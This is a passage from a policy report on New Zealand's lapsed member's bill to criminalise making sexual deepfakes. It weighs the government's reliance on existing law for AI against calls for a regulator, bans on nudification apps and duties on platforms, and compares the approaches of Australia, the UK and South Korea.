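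The government backed the social media proposal and on 24 August introduced its own bill requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to check that users were over 16. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon said the same day that it would not reach a first reading before the election, according to NEWS WIRE's *Nine sitting days left and about 100 bills still waiting in Parliament* (2026). Labour offered the votes to pass it, but Upston also said there was too little time. Government adoption could have helped McClure's bill if it had come in May 2025, when she asked for it, but by August 2026 it was too late even for a bill that ministers wanted.

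### The bill after the election

A new House can vote to reinstate a lapsed bill at the stage it had reached. If reinstated, McClure's bill would probably return to a select committee, which could draw on the existing submissions. Otherwise, she or another MP would have to lodge it again and then enter the ballot, collect 61 signatures or persuade a minister to adopt it.

McClure is almost certainly still an MP. ACT ranked her ninth on its party list (Farrar, 2026, *The 2026 ACT Party List*) and won 13 seats at the election on 7 November. She could have missed out only if at least five ACT candidates ranked below her had won local electorates.

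Who will govern is less certain. The official results on 27 November gave National 40 seats, ACT 13 and New Zealand First 12, according to Inquisitr's *New Zealand PM Luxon's coalition falls a seat short of majority* (2026). Together they have 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority. The centrist Opportunity Party won seven. Luxon met its leader, Qiulae Wong, on 29 November, and his office called the talks "constructive". Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, describes Luxon as caretaker prime minister and thinks a new government is unlikely before the new year. Another election is possible if the parties cannot reach a deal.

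It is unclear whether any party has promised to reinstate the bill. Before the election, New Zealand First leader Winston Peters said the next coalition agreement would include the 56 members' bills his MPs had lodged during the term, NEWS WIRE reported. ACT could ask for the same commitment on McClure's bill in the coalition talks, and the partners that governed with it have already voted for the bill once.

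Skipping the ballot also looks more realistic than it did in 2025. If Luxon governs with Opportunity's support, the signatures of all 58 MPs outside that arrangement would count towards the 61 needed. McClure's would count too if she stayed out of the executive, so if all 58 signed, she would need only two more government backbenchers. But nearly every opposition MP would have to sign a bill from ACT, and in 2025 only Te Pāti Māori's MPs did.

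## Existing law or rules for AI

McClure's bill would deal with sexual deepfakes without creating any rules for AI. This fits a policy that Cabinet agreed to in July 2024, before she wrote the bill, to rely on existing law where it could and not to develop a separate AI act. The government gave its reasons in a Cabinet paper that year and in a national AI strategy in July 2025, neither of which mentions deepfakes.

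### The promise to update old laws

Judith Collins, then the minister for science and technology, proposed a "light-touch, proportionate and risk-based approach" to AI in a 2024 Cabinet paper, *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence*, prepared by officials at the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE). Under this approach, ministers would regulate AI only to unlock innovation or address acute risks, and even then they would try existing mechanisms first.

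Collins had two main reasons. Privacy, consumer protection and human rights law consists largely of general principles that apply to any technology, and Parliament can update it if AI causes a new kind of harm. AI also has so many uses that rules based on "speculated harms" could be far too broad and hold back productivity. She also worried about the economy, since businesses were slow to take up AI, partly because they did not know what rules might follow.

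The Privacy Commissioner agreed that New Zealand did not yet need a law specific to AI, but thought the government's planned work would take too long. He wanted the government to settle how existing laws applied to AI, which would show which laws needed strengthening. Sexual deepfakes were already a good example of where the law needed strengthening. Before the 2022 reform, Hunt and other submitters had asked MPs to cover synthesised images, but MPs did not change the definition.

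MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) came out two months after McClure held up her picture in Parliament. It repeats the Cabinet paper's case for relying on existing law and adds a firmer commitment to update legislation "where new risks and unintended interactions with AI arise". But the strategy, subtitled "Investing with confidence", is mainly a plan to get businesses using AI, which helps explain why it leaves out sexual offences. It lists media coverage of "AI misuse" among the reasons firms doubt the technology's value. Some critics called the strategy "worryingly light" on ethical considerations, according to RNZ's *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025). A more practical weakness is that it gives no minister the job of finding outdated laws and sets no deadline for fixing them.

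### "A simple tweak to existing laws"

On the day her bill came out of the ballot, McClure described it in much the same terms as the government had used for its policy. In ACT New Zealand's *Parliament will vote on ACT MP's bill to ban deepfake abuse* (2025), she called it "a simple tweak to existing laws" and said it did not seek to "create a new regulatory regime".

The bill's wording supports her, since it never mentions AI. The bill also meets Collins's test for intervening, because the harm is serious and already happening. It can therefore be read as confirming that the government's approach works, since Parliament could deal with a new harm from AI by widening one definition in two old Acts.

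This argument is flawed because the old law was less neutral about technology than ministers assumed. The Crimes Act definition is based on a camera recording a real scene. Section 22 of the HDCA is much closer to the neutral law that Collins described, but it requires proof of intent to harm.

Privacy law does little for victims of deepfakes, although both documents list it first among existing protections. The Privacy Commissioner's office told MPs in June 2026 that the Privacy Act generally does not bind individuals acting in their personal lives, and individuals make most intimate deepfakes. The Act does apply to conduct that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and many sexual fakes would probably meet that test. But it gives victims no right to have information erased, and the preferred way to settle complaints is conciliation, which could further harm a victim who has to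 face the person who made a sexual fake of her. The office concluded that the Privacy Act needs amending, and that even an amended Act could not solve the problem alone.

Calling the change "simple" also understates it, because it would make creating a fake a crime even if nobody else ever sees it. The change deserves more scrutiny than the word "tweak" suggests.

### A known gap and no minister to close it

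The bill's history is harder for the government to defend than its wording. MPs knew about the gap in the law by 2021, and in 2025 the government promised to update laws when AI exposed new risks. But it left this update to a backbencher, whose bill had to be drawn at random in a ballot before it could be debated, and who then ran out of time.

New Zealand did not necessarily need an AI act. The government's own stalking offence names artificial intelligence, so the government could bring AI into criminal law when a minister took charge of the work. Britain also criminalised sexual deepfakes without first settling how to regulate AI in general. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, still found the law on AI "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating it.

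An AI act might not have closed the gap, because it could put duties on the companies that build or sell AI systems without changing the definition of an intimate visual recording. The problem was that the old laws had not been kept up to date. Relying on them works only if someone in government checks whether they still cover new kinds of harm and can get time in the House to change them.

### Grok and the companies that make the tools

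In January 2026, people were using Grok, the AI chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to digitally undress women and girls. Mudgway, in *NZ is criminalising sexualised deepfakes*, puts the total at potentially three million sexualised images, while InternetNZ says people could generate thousands of deepfakes an hour. These figures do not measure how many New Zealanders made or appeared in such images.

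If McClure's bill had been in force, a New Zealander who asked Grok for a nude picture of a classmate could have faced the same charge as someone who used a nudification app. The company behind Grok would have been much harder to prosecute for helping the user, because prosecutors would have had to prove that it intended to help, and overseas companies are difficult to bring before a New Zealand court. Police would have had to find and charge users one at a time, although the company could have stopped many of them at once by changing its software.

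The bill would increase the legal risk for websites that knowingly host sexual fakes, but it places no duty on the companies that make the tools. The British committee saw the same problem in British law, which it said "does not target those who actually create and shape the systems".

Ministers did not take over McClure's bill after the Grok episode, so it remained a member's bill. The government did not introduce its own proposal for duties on platforms until August.

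### The case for going further

By then, Parliament's Education and Workforce Committee had already recommended stronger rules. Its final report, published in March 2026, followed an inquiry initiated by ACT's Parmjeet Parmar into the harm young New Zealanders encounter online. The committee called for an independent regulator and a ban on apps that create and distribute deepfakes without consent, according to the National Party's *Final report into youth harm online released by select committee* (2026). It also wanted to make companies more liable for harmful features such as infinite scroll, and to regulate the algorithms that recommend content, according to Amnesty International's *Select Committee calls for online platform transparency and accountability* (2026).

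National's lead member on the inquiry, Carl Bates, said New Zealand should be a "fast-follower", not a "first mover". Collins had used the same idea in her Cabinet paper to mean keeping up with international discussions about AI. Mudgway wrote in May 2026 that Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union were all moving to ban nudification apps. New Zealand already had others to follow, so being a fast-follower was no longer a reason to wait on these apps.

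Mudgway supports McClure's bill but thinks the criminal law has always been late, responding to hidden cameras, then revenge porn and now generative AI only after people had used the technology to abuse others. She wants New Zealand to ban nudification apps and consider wider rules for high-risk AI, which could include compulsory safeguards in image generators, stronger duties on app stores and more openness about training data. She cites an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, which found dozens of nudification and face-swap apps in Apple's and Google's stores, although both companies' policies prohibit sexually explicit content.

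That finding is good evidence that voluntary policies are not enough. But a ban on nudification apps could be hard to enforce, because many of them are disguised as ordinary photo editors. It also would not necessarily cover Grok, which people use for many other things. Mudgway's proposal for compulsory safeguards would suit general-purpose tools better.

Mana Mokopuna, the Children's Commissioner, also wants to ban nudification tools, set up a national regulator and make technology companies more accountable. It asked for more money for Netsafe because it expects complaints to rise if the bill passes. InternetNZ wants an independent regulator that would also run a digital education programme. The Privacy Commissioner's office called McClure's bill "a small but useful step" and asked for further policy work to make sure online services meet their responsibilities.

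Inside the coalition, New Zealand First's David Wilson backed the inquiry's proposed regulator during the first-reading debate in May. In July, McClure herself asked MPs to consider "possible regulation of AI", in the words of the Otago Daily Times, along with more education and a wider overhaul of the law. This seems to conflict with her assurance the previous October that she was not seeking a new regulatory regime, unless she meant only that this bill would not create one. Either way, by July she was no longer presenting the bill as a complete answer.

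### The case against

ACT's distinction between punishing abuse and regulating technology has advantages. A law against making sexual fakes without consent applies to every tool, including those not yet invented. Rules for tools need constant updating and can burden people who use image generators lawfully. A ban on tools in New Zealand also would not remove software that people had already downloaded.

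But selling a tool is also conduct, so Parliament could, without regulating image generators in general, make it a crime to run a service like the website McClure used, which offered to make her look more childlike. Section 251 of the Crimes Act already makes it a crime to supply hacking software knowing that its sole or principal use is to commit crimes. A similar offence for nudification tools would fit the government's preference for existing law, though it would not cover Grok, and foreign operators could still ignore it.

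Critics of a regulator also worry about free speech. If a company can be fined for leaving harmful material online but not for deleting lawful material, it has a reason to delete too much. According to media scholars Daubs and Henry (2026), the government cited free speech as a reason for ending earlier work on an online regulator. MacManus (2026) recounts in *New Zealand is falling behind on tech regulations* that the Department of Internal Affairs drew up plans in 2023 for a regulator that could fine platforms, and that ACT's Brooke van Velden scrapped them as minister. Daubs and Henry argue that such a regulator might have made a social media age limit easier to enforce, or even unnecessary.

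The free-speech objection is strongest against broad powers over "harmful" content, because people disagree about what counts as harmful, and much weaker against a rule limited to sexual images of real people who have not consented. Parmar's objection was more general. She told Newstalk ZB that she was disappointed with the inquiry she had started, amid claims that it was rushing towards regulation without fully considering the consequences (*"Premeditated approach": MP disappointed by Select Committee's inquiry into online harm*, 2026).

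### The government's online safety bill

Education Minister Erica Stanford was in charge of the government's social media bill of August 2026, the Online Safety (Minimum Age and Child Safety Risk Assessment) Bill. The bill is best known for its age limit of 16, but its risk assessment rules are more relevant to deepfakes. *New Zealand’s proposed social media ban for under-16s, explained* (Neville, 2026) reports that platforms would have to assess, at least once a year, the risks they pose to New Zealand users under 18 and give the results to a new regulator within the Department of Internal Affairs.

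News Wire's *Social media ban for under 16s introduced* (2026) reported that a government factsheet lists AI deepfakes among the risks. The regulator could block a platform in New Zealand, and companies could face fines of up to 10 per cent of their global revenue. This goes well beyond voluntary guidance, though the law is about children's online safety rather than AI in general.

It would still do little for many victims of sexual deepfakes. The risk assessments concern children, so they would not directly protect the 30-year-old whose colleague made a fake of her. The bill does not cover messaging apps, including Discord, where the Murphy case began. It also exempts chatbots used mainly for information or productivity. Neither Neville nor News Wire describes any ban on nudification apps, which the inquiry had recommended.

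The parties were much more divided over this bill than over McClure's:

- **National** put the bill forward, but could not pass it without votes from outside the coalition.
- **ACT** opposed it. Its leader, David Seymour, said a fine of 10 per cent of Meta's revenue would be $33 billion and that the company would not pay.
- **New Zealand First** opposed it. Winston Peters said that age checks would cost people "all sorts of freedoms" through digital ID, and he objected to calling it a government bill.
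- **Labour** first sent Stanford a list of 79 matters to address, then promised to support the bill at its first reading, according to Labour Party's *Labour clears way for social media bill to go to select committee* (2026).
- **The Greens** criticised the age limit and wanted to regulate platforms for users of all ages. News Wire did not report how they would vote.

Te Pāti Māori's position is unclear.

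Seymour has a point that a small country would struggle to collect a huge fine from a foreign company. But $33 billion is the maximum, and the regulator could block a platform that refused to comply. Stanford replied that other countries were adopting similar penalties, which would make them harder for companies to ignore. New Zealand First's opposition seems less inconsistent with Wilson's support for a regulator in May because Peters mainly objected to the age checks. Wilson had also asked for an independent national regulator, but the bill would put the regulator inside a government department.

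The online safety bill lapsed without a first reading, and National would need votes from other parties to pass a new version. If ACT and New Zealand First still object to the age limit, the regulator and the risk assessments might have a better chance of passing in a separate bill.

### What other countries do

Australia combines criminal penalties with a regulator. A federal law passed in 2024 allows up to six years in prison for sharing a sexual deepfake without consent, or seven if the person who shares it also made it. MacManus notes that McClure's bill would be broader because it covers making a fake without sharing it. Its maximum sentence is lower, however.

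Australia has also had an eSafety Commissioner since 2015, who can order platforms to remove abusive content. According to the commissioner's office, several popular nudification apps have become unavailable there since the 2024 law. That law punishes people who share images, so the regulator's pressure on the companies probably contributed too. But regulation in Australia has had limits. A study by the regulator found that more than 80 per cent of underage teenagers were still getting onto social media after the country's ban for under-16s began.

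England and Wales treat sharing an intimate deepfake more seriously than making one. Sharing one to cause distress or for sexual gratification carries up to two years in prison, while only magistrates' courts can try the newer offence of making one. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to deal with illegal content and sets fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater. Parliament has since passed the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which includes an offence of facilitating online child sexual exploitation and abuse, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*.

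South Korea's penalties for users are the harshest of the three. Making a sexual deepfake carries up to seven years in prison, and since 2024 knowingly possessing or watching one has carried up to three. McClure's bill would punish possession less severely and would not make watching a crime.
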